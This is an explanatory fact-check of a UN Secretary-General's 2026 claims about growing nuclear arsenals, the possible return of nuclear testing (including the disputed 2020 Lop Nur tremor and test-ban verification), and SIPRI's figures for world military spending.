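A longer series, which FAS produces for Norwegian People's Aid, shows that the number of usable warheads reached a low of 9,272 in 2017. It has risen every year since, by a total of 473, or about 5 per cent, so the growth had lasted nine years when Guterres spoke.

His phrase is fair if it means that this is the first sustained growth since the Cold War, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the numbers had only just started to rise. There is also no good evidence of a sudden acceleration. According to figures in Global Issues' *Nuclear Weapons, Far from Diminishing, Keep Rising* (2025), the count rose by only 19 during 2024, from 9,585 to 9,604. It then rose by 141 during 2025, mostly because of the Russian reassessment. Without that change, the 2025 increase was about 40, close to the average of about 45 a year from 2017 to early 2024.

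China accounts for most of the growth since 2017. Outside analysts estimated that it had fewer than 300 warheads then, so it has added more than 320. The American stockpile has shrunk slightly, from an official count of 3,822 in September 2017 to about 3,700.

The total inventory has not risen since 1986, but it is now falling much more slowly. It fell by 470 warheads in 2017, from 14,935 to 14,465, according to the SIPRI figures in the World Economic Forum's *The state of the world’s nuclear arsenal in 3 charts* (2018). The United States and Russia were finishing their New START cuts that year. On either version of the 2025 figure, the inventory is now falling less than a third as fast.

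Guterres's April warning and his September call to maintain the reduction in arsenals are both defensible if the warning was about usable warheads and the call was about all warheads, including retired ones. The two counts are easy to mix up. For example, Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026) leaves retired warheads out of each country's figure but includes them in the world total.

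### Which arsenals are growing

Euronews (2026) reported in March that nearly all nine nuclear-armed states have begun to enlarge their arsenals or announced plans to. Israel, with about 90 warheads, seems to be the exception. But the evidence ranges from warheads a country has probably already built to a limit on warhead numbers it may never reach.

SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads, up from 600 a year earlier and about 500 at the start of 2024. In 2022 the Pentagon forecast that China would have about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. To reach that number, China would have to add 75 to 95 a year, depending on whether the deadline is the start or the end of 2030. By SIPRI's estimates, it added about 100 in 2024 but only 20 in 2025.

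China has added missile silos faster than warheads. It now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, including about 320 silos in three new fields in the north. The Pentagon said in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into those silos. There is no public evidence that these missiles carry nuclear warheads, and Kristensen and Korda think China still keeps the great majority of its warheads in storage.

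China says it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires and would never use nuclear weapons first. The silos are compatible with that policy, but they suggest that China's idea of the minimum has changed. Solid-fuelled missiles in silos, together with new early-warning satellites, would let China fire back before an attacker's warheads landed. Keeping that option requires more missiles ready to launch than planning to retaliate days later with whatever survives.

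In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered the first increase in France's nuclear stockpile in decades, but he gave no number and said that France would no longer disclose the stockpile's size. France has about 290 warheads, and in 2020 Macron had put the figure at under 300. The best indication of the increase's size is his plan for two more squadrons of nuclear-capable Rafale aircraft by 2035, which would probably double the present fleet of about 50. France currently has about one air-launched warhead for each of these aircraft, so at that ratio the new squadrons would need about 50 more warheads.

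The British case is weaker evidence of growth. In 2021 the government raised the upper limit on its stockpile to 260 warheads. It had planned to reduce the stockpile to 180 by the mid-2020s, but Kristensen and colleagues think that reduction never happened and the stockpile stayed at about 225, which leaves room for about 35 more under the new limit. There is no public evidence that Britain has started adding warheads, but the government also stopped publishing its stockpile numbers in 2021, so outsiders might not notice if it had.

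India probably has about 190 warheads, ten more than a year earlier, and is thought to be making more for new missiles that can reach all of China. The sources seem to disagree about Pakistan. Norwegian People's Aid lists it among the countries that expanded their arsenals in 2025, while Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had 170 warheads in both years. The most likely explanation is that Norwegian People's Aid is describing a trend over several years. Pakistan is still accumulating plutonium and enriched uranium, so its arsenal will probably grow again.

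North Korea's arsenal grew by the largest percentage, from about 50 assembled warheads to about 60. The country may have enough material for at least 90, and it says it aims to expand its arsenal "exponentially".

The United States and Russia hold about 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads, so a modest percentage change in either stockpile would outweigh changes in the smaller arsenals. The American stockpile is flat for now, but a planned nuclear cruise missile for the navy could bring its first significant increase since 1996, depending on which warhead the government chooses. Russia contributes more than any other country to the rise in SIPRI's count, but the evidence that its stockpile is growing is thin. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, predicted in 2020 that the Russian stockpile would grow significantly over the next decade, mainly in shorter-range weapons.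 In March 2026 the State Department reported no sign so far of a large-scale increase in those weapons.

### How outsiders count

Nobody outside these governments counts warheads directly, so estimates start from official statements where they exist. The American estimate is the most certain because the US government has published its own count, 3,748 warheads as of September 2023. Kristensen and colleagues subtract the number they think it has retired since then.

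For most other countries, researchers estimate the number of warheads from the launchers. They find missiles, silos, submarines and aircraft in satellite pictures, parades and government reports, then judge how many have a nuclear role and how many warheads each would carry. These judgements can change the estimate considerably, as they do for China. It has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, an intermediate-range missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Kristensen and Korda assume that a third of these launchers have a nuclear role, with one warhead each, which gives 100 warheads. If half did, China would have 50 more, which exceeds its entire estimated growth in 2025. They also assign only 150 warheads to the 320 northern silos, and one warhead per silo would add another 170.

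The plutonium and highly enriched uranium a country has made limit the size of its arsenal. An appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter, by researchers for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, estimates that China has 2.9 tonnes of plutonium available for weapons, give or take 0.6. At four kilograms per warhead, a common assumption, that is enough for about 725 warheads, with a range of 575 to 875. On these estimates, China would have to make more plutonium or use less in each warhead to reach 1,000. It stopped producing plutonium for weapons in 1991, and its last declaration of civilian stocks was for the end of 2016, so the Pentagon's forecast depends partly on production that outsiders can't easily see.

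For other countries, the limit set by fissile material is too loose to narrow warhead estimates much. Estimates of North Korea's highly enriched uranium run from 330 to 1,860 kilograms, nearly a sixfold range. Russia has 672 tonnes, with a margin of error of 120 tonnes either way. By the IAEA's yardstick of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for a bomb, that margin alone would be enough for more than 4,000 bombs, roughly as many as Russia's entire stockpile. Israel has produced enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads, and the usual estimate of 90 is based on the number of aircraft and missiles that could carry them and on American intelligence estimates.

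Intelligence agencies provide a partial cross-check. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, Richard Correll, told Congress that Russia's stockpile was about 4,600 warheads. Kristensen and Korda think it is closer to 4,400. The estimates differ by only about 4 per cent, which is close for a secret arsenal, but the gap of 200 warheads is larger than the global increase Kristensen and Korda report.

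The trend is still useful, because an error that stays the same each year cancels out when one year's estimate is subtracted from another's. A consistent method can therefore measure changes in an arsenal more accurately than its size. But when researchers correct an estimate using new information, as they did for Russia, the correction looks like growth. Norwegian People's Aid sensibly advises readers to look at each country's trend over several years. China's build-up is beyond serious doubt over that period, but an estimated change of ten warheads in India or North Korea in a single year could easily be wrong.

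Kristensen, Korda and a handful of colleagues at FAS make the warhead estimates that SIPRI, Norwegian People's Aid and Our World in Data all publish. The researchers are careful and explain their assumptions, but because the three organisations share a source, their agreement does not independently confirm the numbers.

### More secrecy, wider errors

Governments are giving this small group less information. The United States published the size of its stockpile for most of the 2010s, stopped in 2019 under Trump and resumed under Joe Biden. It then withheld the figures for several years before releasing them again in 2024. The second Trump administration has not published them. Britain stopped publishing its figures in 2021 and France stopped in 2026, while the official American and Russian deployment data ended with New START.

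Meanwhile, some governments have begun to publish more about their rivals' arsenals. Norwegian People's Aid calls this "adversarial transparency" and says states do it to justify enlarging their own arsenals. The United States did not publish estimates of Russian and Chinese arsenals before 2018. Such estimates can be accurate, as Correll's was close to the independent one. But the institutions that produce them have an interest in the result, and the 2020 forecast about Russia has so far proved inaccurate. A government can best counter an inflated estimate by publishing its own number, which China has never done.

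### When the total could start to rise

Kristensen and Korda expect the total inventory to start rising because dismantlement appears to be slowing while new warheads are entering stockpiles faster. But by their figures, the number of retired American and Russian warheads awaiting dismantlement fell by 265 in 2025, so the two countries must have dismantled at least that many. Even if all 131 warheads added to the stockpile were new, dismantlement was still twice as fast as production.

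Norwegian People's Aid therefore overstates the case when it writes that dismantlement is "no longer keeping pace" with new warheads, since its own warhead total fell by 144. Euronews quoted Kristensen as telling reporters in March 2026 that "the era of nuclear reduction is over", which was also slightly premature unless he meant only usable weapons.

The total does look likely to start rising, though. If China went back to adding 100 warheads a year, and France, India and North Korea together added 30, the total would rise once dismantlement fell below 130 a year, half the 2025 rate. Official figures have come in far below researchers' assumptions before, as they did for 2020, when the United States dismantled only 184 warheads. At last year's pace, Russia would also run out of retired warheads in about eight years and the United States in about ten. After that, the total could fall only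 if governments retired more of the weapons they now consider useful.

Dismantling a warhead does not necessarily destroy its nuclear components. The United States stores nearly 20,000 plutonium cores from old warheads in Texas and perhaps 4,000 of the accompanying uranium components in Tennessee. None of these counts as a warhead. SIPRI's researchers think another 340 American missile warheads may be in long-term storage outside the stockpile until engineers rebuild them as a newer type.

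### Compared with the Cold War

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986. Today's total is about 17 per cent of that. Even if the number is now rising for the first time in decades, it would take nearly six centuries to return to the peak at a rate of 100 warheads a year. The great majority of the reduction came in the 1990s, so recent diplomacy does not explain most of the decline.

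Warhead numbers are below their peak, as they were in the 1950s, but Kristensen and colleagues warn against taking comfort from the comparison because today's forces are vastly more capable. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons* also points out that the number of warheads is a poor measure of destructive power. Global Issues reported an estimate that the world's usable warheads had a combined yield equal to about 146,500 Hiroshima bombs in early 2025. A year later there were more warheads, but their estimated yield had fallen to about 135,500 Hiroshima bombs. Revised estimates and the US Air Force's apparent withdrawal of its largest bomb, the B83, may each explain part of the drop.

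Norwegian People's Aid estimates that China has 6 per cent of the world's usable warheads but 15 per cent of their explosive power, though nobody outside China knows the yields of its weapons with any confidence. Total yield can also be misleading, because a more accurate bomb can destroy the same target with a smaller explosion. The new American B61-12, for example, has a guided tail that makes it more accurate. An air force that replaced its older bombs with weapons like this could report fewer megatons and still threaten the same targets.

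## What counts as a nuclear test, and whether testing is returning

Governments used to explode new warheads to find out whether they worked. Guterres said in April that testing was "back on the table", which fairly described what governments were threatening to do. No state has openly set off a nuclear explosion since North Korea in September 2017. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that monitors test explosions, told a United Nations meeting that "fewer than a dozen" had taken place since 1996, after about 2,000 in the preceding 50 years.

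It is harder to tell whether anyone has been testing in secret. The United States says that Russia and China have set off nuclear explosions too small for outsiders to identify, and Trump has given this as his reason for ordering American tests. The public evidence against China consists of a tiny tremor in June 2020.

### Four activities called nuclear tests

When a plutonium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes fewer than one further split on average, the reaction dies out. At an average of 0.9, each initial split leads to only about ten in all (1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10). Above one, the reaction grows. If the number of splits doubled at every step, the 80th step alone would use up roughly half a kilogram of plutonium. The whole process would take about a millionth of a second and release as much energy as thousands of tonnes of TNT.

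People use "nuclear test" for activities on both sides of this threshold, and also for missile launches that involve no nuclear reaction in a warhead.

| Activity | Self-sustaining chain reaction? | Energy from the warhead's nuclear material | Banned by the test-ban treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full explosive test | Yes | Usually thousands of tonnes of TNT or more | Yes |
| Very low-yield ("hydronuclear") test | Yes, briefly | From under a kilogram to some tonnes of TNT | Yes |
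| Subcritical experiment | No | Negligible | No |
| Missile flight test | No | None, because the warhead is a dummy | No |

A full test shows whether a complete design works. In a subcritical experiment, scientists use chemical explosives to squeeze a small amount of plutonium and measure how it behaves, which helps them check computer models of ageing warheads.

Very low-yield tests are mostly useful for safety. Designers use them to check that a warhead won't produce a nuclear explosion if one of its chemical charges goes off by accident. The United States ran several series of such tests in the 1950s, and they sometimes went wrong. In 1957, one called Coulomb-C unexpectedly released the energy of 500 tons of TNT, and people had to leave a large part of the Nevada test site, according to *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by Rodgers and Bermudez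 of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

### The treaty that bans explosions

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so the nuclear powers that joined it moved their tests underground. In the mid-1990s, negotiators in Geneva worked on a treaty to ban underground tests too, but could not reach the consensus their forum required. Supporters took the unusual step of bringing the text to the UN General Assembly instead, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international federation of doctors against nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

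Article I of the treaty prohibits any nuclear explosion but does not define one. During the negotiations, the five nuclear-weapon states agreed that the ban covers every test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small the yield. Diplomats call this the zero-yield standard, a slightly misleading name because a few atoms also split in the subcritical experiments it permits. Rodgers and Bermudez call the standard more of a political distinction than a technical one, since it is difficult to say exactly where a self-sustaining reaction begins. Verification is probably a bigger problem than the definition, which even American critics of the treaty accept. Scientists running an experiment can usually work out which side of the threshold it fell on, but a foreign government cannot.

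The treaty can enter into force only when 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, have ratified it. Nine have not. As Mukhatzhanova and Alvira explain in *Nuclear Testing* (2026), a briefing for the NPT conference, the United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

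Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. Russian officials presented the withdrawal as a response to the United States not ratifying the treaty for more than two decades, and said Russia was ready to test if the United States did. Russia remains a signatory, so it has the same legal position as the United States and China.

A state that has signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) but not ratified it still has a duty under international law not to defeat the treaty's purpose. In 2016 the five nuclear-weapon states said that a test explosion would do so. A government can end this duty by making clear that it no longer intends to join, and the second Trump administration has come close to that. In 2025 the United States cast the only vote against a UN committee's resolution supporting the treaty, and its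 delegation explained that it was "not currently pursuing CTBT ratification". The duty probably still applies, because "currently" leaves open the possibility of ratifying later.

### What the monitoring network can detect

The treaty's monitoring network already works, although the treaty is not in force. Its more than 300 facilities detect vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases in the atmosphere. They detected all six of North Korea's tests. The network's data can also clear a country of suspicion, as Floyd has said happened with Iran after earthquakes there.

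According to Floyd, the network can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. It often records smaller events but cannot always tell what caused them. The negotiators expected this problem, so the treaty would let members demand an explanation from a suspected state and ask for inspectors to search the site at short notice. Neither measure is available until the treaty enters into force.

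At an August 2026 meeting of the treaty's preparatory body, the European Union raised funding difficulties that threaten the monitoring work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

### Trump's order and the attempts to interpret it

On 30 October 2025, shortly before he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, Trump wrote that because of "other countries' testing programs" he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". The order was puzzling because, as *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out, the Department of Energy is responsible for testing nuclear warheads. The Department of War does test the missiles that carry them. Within the previous week, Putin had announced trials of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and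 neither trial involved a nuclear explosion. Some people therefore thought Trump was asking for more missile flights.

A few days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would be "non-critical". He probably meant subcritical experiments, which the United States already carries out in Nevada. The vice-president and the defence secretary also discussed the order without clarifying it. In February 2026 DiNanno gave a more worrying explanation when he told the Conference on Disarmament that Russia and China had been conducting nuclear explosions. If "equal basis" means doing what rivals allegedly do, the order would cover explosions too.

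There are signs of a plan to test, though its content is unclear. *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026) describes an internal planning document from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after American warheads. Officials there intend to "execute the President's directive" on testing before the end of 2028. A subcritical experiment could satisfy that wording without a nuclear explosion. In a September talk, published as the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Kimball, who directs the association, said the administration had taken no active steps towards explosive testing during 2026. He believed the White House was still exploring its options.

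Russia reacted within a week. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov proposed starting preparations for a nuclear test and said Russia could carry one out at short notice on Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site. Putin asked officials for proposals but did not order a test. He had earlier promised that Russia would not be the first to test.

Trump and Putin have therefore both made testing conditional on what others do. This would be fairly stable if everyone agreed on whether a test had happened. But Trump thinks Russia and China have already tested, so he would not see a US test as going first, though Putin presumably would. Floyd warned in April that a single test could start a spiral that "may never be able to be stopped", Newsday reported.

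### The tremor of 22 June 2020

DiNanno accused China of carrying out an explosive test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had hidden its activities by "decoupling", which means exploding a device in a large underground cavity. Much less of the energy enters the rock than in an ordinary underground test, where the device is packed tightly in place, so distant instruments record a weaker signal.

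At first, there was little public evidence of a test. Floyd said on the day of DiNanno's speech that the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear analyst who co-hosts the podcast on Trump's order, also found no sign of a test in public seismic records, according to Michigan Public (2026).

On 17 February Yeaw made a claim that outsiders could check. He said a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site in the western region of Xinjiang. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quoted him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. The event was much smaller than China's documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996, which had magnitudes of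 4.9 to 6.5, according to RCTWG (2026), an earthquake and tsunami education group in California. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so even the weakest of those tests shook the ground about 140 times as strongly (10^(4.9 − 2.75) ≈ 141).

Floyd then confirmed that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 universal time. He said they were far too small for the data to establish a cause. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, found it odd that Floyd had reported nothing suspicious eleven days earlier. The two statements are compatible, because an event too weak to identify does not have the characteristics of a nuclear test. But his first statement led many people to think the instruments had recorded nothing.

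Two days later NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that specialises in detecting nuclear tests, published its own analysis. It found one candidate event, of magnitude 2.5 to 3.0, with relatively strong compressional waves. This fits an explosion, which pushes outward in every direction and tends to make strong compressional waves. An earthquake makes more shear waves because two blocks of rock slide past each other. But small earthquakes can look like explosions, especially when the data come from a single good station, and NORSAR could not rule out an earthquake. Earthquakes do happen in the area, and Rodgers and Bermudez found that the US Geological Survey had recorded one of magnitude 4.1 later the same day, about 200 kilometres from the test site.

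The location is also in dispute. Yeaw placed the event at the Lop Nur testing grounds. Floyd's coordinates for the two events are more than 100 kilometres from the area where China used to test, and about 60 kilometres from each other. The coordinates seem to help China, but they are weak evidence for either government because it is hard to fix a position with one station, and they could be far off.

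Rodgers and Bermudez also compared satellite pictures of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. China could have used another part of the site, or worked underground without leaving visible traces. Other analysts have noticed considerable activity at one of the tunnels since 2020, which suggests China is keeping the site ready for something. But the United States and Russia also keep their old test sites ready, and all three countries work on weapons at these sites.

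The best evidence of a test would be radioactive gas or particles from the explosion, but Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding any. A deep, well-sealed test might not leak enough to detect. Zhou (2026) reports in *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations* that China's foreign ministry called the accusation entirely baseless and said Washington was inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. The ministry did not comment on the seismic events.

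The public evidence is compatible with a nuclear test, a chemical explosion or a small earthquake. American intelligence agencies may well have better evidence, such as intercepted communications, and they have been suspicious of Lop Nur since at least 2019. But Yeaw based his public case on the seismic record, which doesn't justify his degree of confidence.

### How large an explosion would it have been?

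Seismologists estimate the energy of an underground explosion from its magnitude. A widely used formula, based on Soviet tests in hard rock in Kazakhstan, is

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in thousands of tonnes of TNT. For a magnitude of 2.75, log₁₀ Y = (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 ≈ −2.27, so Y is about 0.0054, or 5.4 tonnes of TNT. NORSAR's published estimate is 3 to 15 tonnes. The formula comes from much larger explosions, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three here.

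Exploding a nuclear device in a large underground cavity, known as decoupling, weakens the seismic signal. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a US National Academy of Sciences finding that decoupling in rock makes an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. The effect is greater in salt. When the United States exploded a device in a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome in the 1966 Sterling test, the signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been without the cavity.

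| Assumption about the explosion | Calculation | Implied yield |
|---|---|---|
| No cavity | 5.4 tonnes | about 5 tonnes |
| Cavity in rock | 5.4 × 20 to 5.4 × 40 | about 110 to 220 tonnes |
| Cavity in salt, as in Sterling | 5.4 × 70 | about 380 tonnes |

Rodgers and Bermudez think Lop Nur's geology suits decoupling because of its salt lake. However, China dug its test tunnels into rocky hills, so the estimate for rock is probably the better guide. Using NORSAR's range instead of the single value of 5.4 gives an estimate of 60 to 600 tonnes for a cavity in rock.

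The American account is hard to reconcile with these figures. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaigners and former officials, Yeaw said a 10-ton explosion caused the tremor. That estimate is reasonable if there was no cavity, but if China had set off 10 tons in a good cavity in rock, the magnitude would have been only about 1.75 to 2. Either the decoupling was poor, or 10 tons is how large the explosion seemed from a distance and the real yield was in the hundreds of tons.

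The difference matters for what China might have learned. A yield of a few tonnes could come from a safety test, or from an experiment that was meant to stay subcritical but slightly exceeded that limit. A 200-tonne explosion in a carefully built cavity would be hard to produce by mistake, although the Coulomb-C safety test greatly exceeded its expected yield. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that China might want data for low-yield battlefield weapons, or for warheads small enough to fit several on one missile. They also suggest that Chinese scientists may have wanted to learn how to recognise another country's decoupled test.

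### The explosion in Nevada

American scientists have been doing this last kind of research with chemical explosives. On 30 September 2026, they set off a charge in a tunnel at the Nevada test site to imitate a decoupled nuclear test (NNSA, 2026). They added radioactive tracers to study how gases from an underground explosion might escape. They also recorded ground movement, low-pitched sound and electromagnetic signals, and took chemical samples. NNSA did not announce the size of the charge.

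The treaty permits this sort of experiment because no nuclear explosion takes place. Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the aim was to improve detection of the kind of test China is accused of. NNSA ran similar experiments between 2021 and 2023, and Rodgers and Bermudez think the results may explain why American officials became much more definite about the 2020 event. If so, publishing them would let seismologists in other countries apply the same methods to the Makanchi recording.

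New measurements can help analysts interpret the old signal, but only within the limits of what the station in Kazakhstan recorded. The experiment will probably be more useful for identifying future tests, particularly if the improved methods reach the international network as well as American intelligence agencies.

### The case for testing again

Trump and his officials argue that if Russia and China secretly run small tests while the United States obeys a stricter rule, they unfairly gain knowledge that it denies itself. The Arms Control Association expected American officials to tell the NPT conference that this put their country at an "intolerable disadvantage". The accusations against Russia are older than those against China. In 2019 the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia had conducted tests with some nuclear yield. The agency gave no dates, and Russia denies the claim.

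At a meeting in New York on 8 October 2026, Yeaw also said the CTBT's verification system was not fit to check compliance with a zero-yield rule, according to Kimball's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (Arms Control Association, 2026). In its announcement of the event, the American mission to the UN had called the norm against testing an "illusion created by an unverifiable treaty".

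Others want tests for technical reasons. Robert O'Brien, national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued in 2024 that the United States should test new weapons in the real world instead of relying on computer models. The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992, so most of the people who maintain the arsenal have never taken part in a test. The government is also planning warheads that differ from those it tested during the Cold War.

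### The case against

The people responsible for American warheads don't think explosive tests are necessary. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, told Congress in 2025 that he "would not advise" testing, because the country already had more test data than anyone else. In March 2026 Correll's command supported the latest official finding that the arsenal is safe and reliable without tests. Because these are Trump's own officials, the technical case for testing is hard to sustain at present. It could strengthen if a future warhead differed greatly from proven designs.

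A return to testing would also help other countries more than the United States. The United States has conducted 1,054 tests and Russia 715, but China only about 45 by the usual count. Experts interviewed for Losey's *Experts* (2025) agreed that American tests would lead other countries to test and give them a chance to catch up. India, Pakistan and North Korea have even less test data than China, so they may have the most to gain.

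Even if the accusations are true, the argument about fairness is weaker than it sounds. An American test would not take away anything Russia or China had learned. A small one would teach the United States little, since it ran many of them decades ago. In 2012 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that Russia and the United States would probably need several multi-kiloton tests to deploy new strategic weapons beyond their experience. It also thought other countries would probably detect explosions of that size, even with efforts to hide them. China has less experience, so small secret tests might be more useful to it.

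Yeaw is right that nobody can verify a zero-yield rule from a distance. But a country that wants better verification has a reason to bring the CTBT into force, because inspectors could then visit suspicious sites. They might miss a very small test, but inspections would make cheating riskier. The United States says it is keeping to the zero-yield standard, and if it is, it would lose little by accepting inspections.

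Fallout from atmospheric tests spread across the Pacific, Kazakhstan, the western United States and elsewhere, and the joint statement attributes hundreds of thousands of deaths to it. New tests would almost certainly take place underground, where the risk to public health is much smaller, though gas can still leak.

Rodgers and Bermudez oppose full-scale tests but offer a compromise if Trump insists on testing. The main powers could allow very small explosions, perhaps below 500 tons, as long as they openly monitored one another's tests. This would be better than a secret competition, but it would officially approve the experiments that benefit China most, and explosions of a size that can help with weapon design as well as safety. It would also replace a limit of zero with one that governments could keep disputing.

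### Letting rivals watch

In 2023, Jill Hruby, then the head of NNSA, made a less drastic proposal, under which the United States, Russia and China would observe one another's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. A self-sustaining chain reaction gives off far more neutrons and gamma rays than a subcritical experiment, so a nearby detector could distinguish between them. Scientists would have to set up the measurements so that they did not reveal warhead designs. The visits would resolve questions about known sites but would not cover secret ones.

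France, Britain and the United States took up part of this idea in May 2026, during the NPT conference. They proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states discuss ways to build confidence about test monitoring, including better detection of tests "of any yield". The three governments said the aim was adherence to the zero-yield standard. The Trump administration thus endorsed the standard five months before its diplomats in New York dismissed the norm against testing as an illusion.

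American officials have also been talking to China about the 2020 event and China's growing arsenal. According to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), CNN reported on 6 October that the two countries had discussed visits to each other's nuclear facilities, and that China had raised the idea first. Three days later, senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had made no such proposal. The five nuclear-weapon states met privately in New York that same week, but none has said publicly whether they discussed testing.

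## What the $2.7 trillion measures

The $2.7 trillion that Guterres gave for the world's military spending "last year" is the total for 2024, not 2025. He took it from his own UN report, *The Security We Need*, which he published in September 2025 at the General Assembly's request and which relied on SIPRI's data. It also compares military spending with development aid and with the combined GDP of African countries, and he repeated both comparisons in the speech.

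The wrong date may have come from rewording an earlier speech. At the start of 2026, Guterres said in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Conference on Disarmament* that the UN "found last year" that spending had reached $2.7 trillion. That date was correct, because the report came out in 2025. In April he used "last year" to date the spending itself.

SIPRI's total for world military spending in 2025, released on the day Guterres spoke, was $2,887 billion, so his figure of $2.7 trillion for that year was about $187 billion too low. He was right about the trend, since spending rose for the eleventh year in a row.

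### What SIPRI counts

The SIPRI (2026) fact sheet defines military expenditure as spending on armed forces, defence ministries, other defence agencies, military space activities, and paramilitary forces trained and equipped to fight. This includes pay, pensions, fuel, maintenance, buildings and research as well as weapons. It excludes civil defence, veterans' benefits and the cost of destroying old weapons. SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026) discourages the term "arms spending" because weapons usually account for a minority of the money. In many developing countries, personnel costs take more than two-thirds of the military budget.

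SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor. It has no usable figures for several countries, including North Korea, Venezuela and the United Arab Emirates, so the world total omits them. Its figures for China and Russia are estimates, and about 79 per cent of Russia's national defence budget is now classified. SIPRI converts budgets at market exchange rates. This understates the size of the Chinese and Russian forces relative to the American ones, because a dollar pays for more soldiers and equipment in those countries.

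Other definitions give different totals. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London put world spending in 2025 at $2.63 trillion, according to GovConExec's *Global Defense Spending Hits $2.63T in 2025 as Europe Drives Growth*. By that count, Guterres's figure was slightly too high. *The True Total US Military Budget Report*, from the Washington watchdog group POGO, put American spending alone at $1.5 trillion or more, against SIPRI's $954 billion. Totals from different organisations are therefore hard to compare, but a single organisation's series can still show a trend.

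SIPRI gives each year's total in that year's dollars, but it calculates growth in constant dollars, which remove the effects of inflation and changing exchange rates. The total of $2,887 billion is about 7 per cent higher than the earlier $2.7 trillion, but real growth was 2.9 per cent. The rest of the increase came from prices, exchange rates and SIPRI's revisions to its older data. The difference can be much larger for a single country. Iran's military spending fell by 5.6 per cent in real terms in 2025, but with inflation at 42 per cent, it must have grown by about a third in rials (0.944 × 1.42 ≈ 1.34).

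### Who spent more in 2025

| Region or country | Spending in 2025 ($ billion) | Real change from 2024 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 1,065 | −6.6% | 37% |
| – United States | 954 | −7.5% | 33% |
| Europe, including Russia | 864 | +14% | 30% |
| Asia and Oceania | 681 | +8.1% | 24% |
| Middle East | 218 | +0.1% | 7.6% |
| Africa | 58 | +8.5% | 2.0% |
| World | 2,887 | +2.9% | 100% |
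| World without the United States | 1,933 | +9.2% | 67% |

The increase of 2.9 per cent was the smallest since 2021, and far below the 9.7 per cent of 2024. SIPRI attributes the slowdown largely to the fall in American spending. Congress approved no military aid for Ukraine in 2025, after approving $127 billion over the previous three years. The United States still increased its investment in both nuclear and conventional weapons. Nan Tian, who directs SIPRI's work on military spending, expects the American decline to be "short-lived". Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026, and Trump has proposed $1.5 trillion for 2027.

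In Europe, German spending rose by 24 per cent to $114 billion and Spanish spending by 50 per cent. The European members of NATO together increased their budgets faster than in any year since 1953. Ukraine spent $84 billion, or 40 per cent of its GDP.

The record total partly reflects a larger world economy. Military spending has grown by 41 per cent in real terms over a decade, so "soared" is a fair word for the dollar amount, but it would be misleading for the share of world GDP, which rose from 2.2 per cent in 2016 to 2.5 per cent in 2025. That was the highest share since 2009, though governments spent roughly 5 to 8 per cent during the Cold War.

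### The comparison with development aid

Guterres said that military spending was thirteen times "all development aid globally". His report compares it only with aid from members of the OECD's Development Assistance Committee, a group of mostly rich donor countries that does not include China or Saudi Arabia. When he launched the report, he correctly called this aid from "the world's wealthiest nations", according to IISD, a research institute on sustainable development. Those donors gave $212.1 billion in 2024 by the figures then available, and $2.7 trillion is 12.7 times that.

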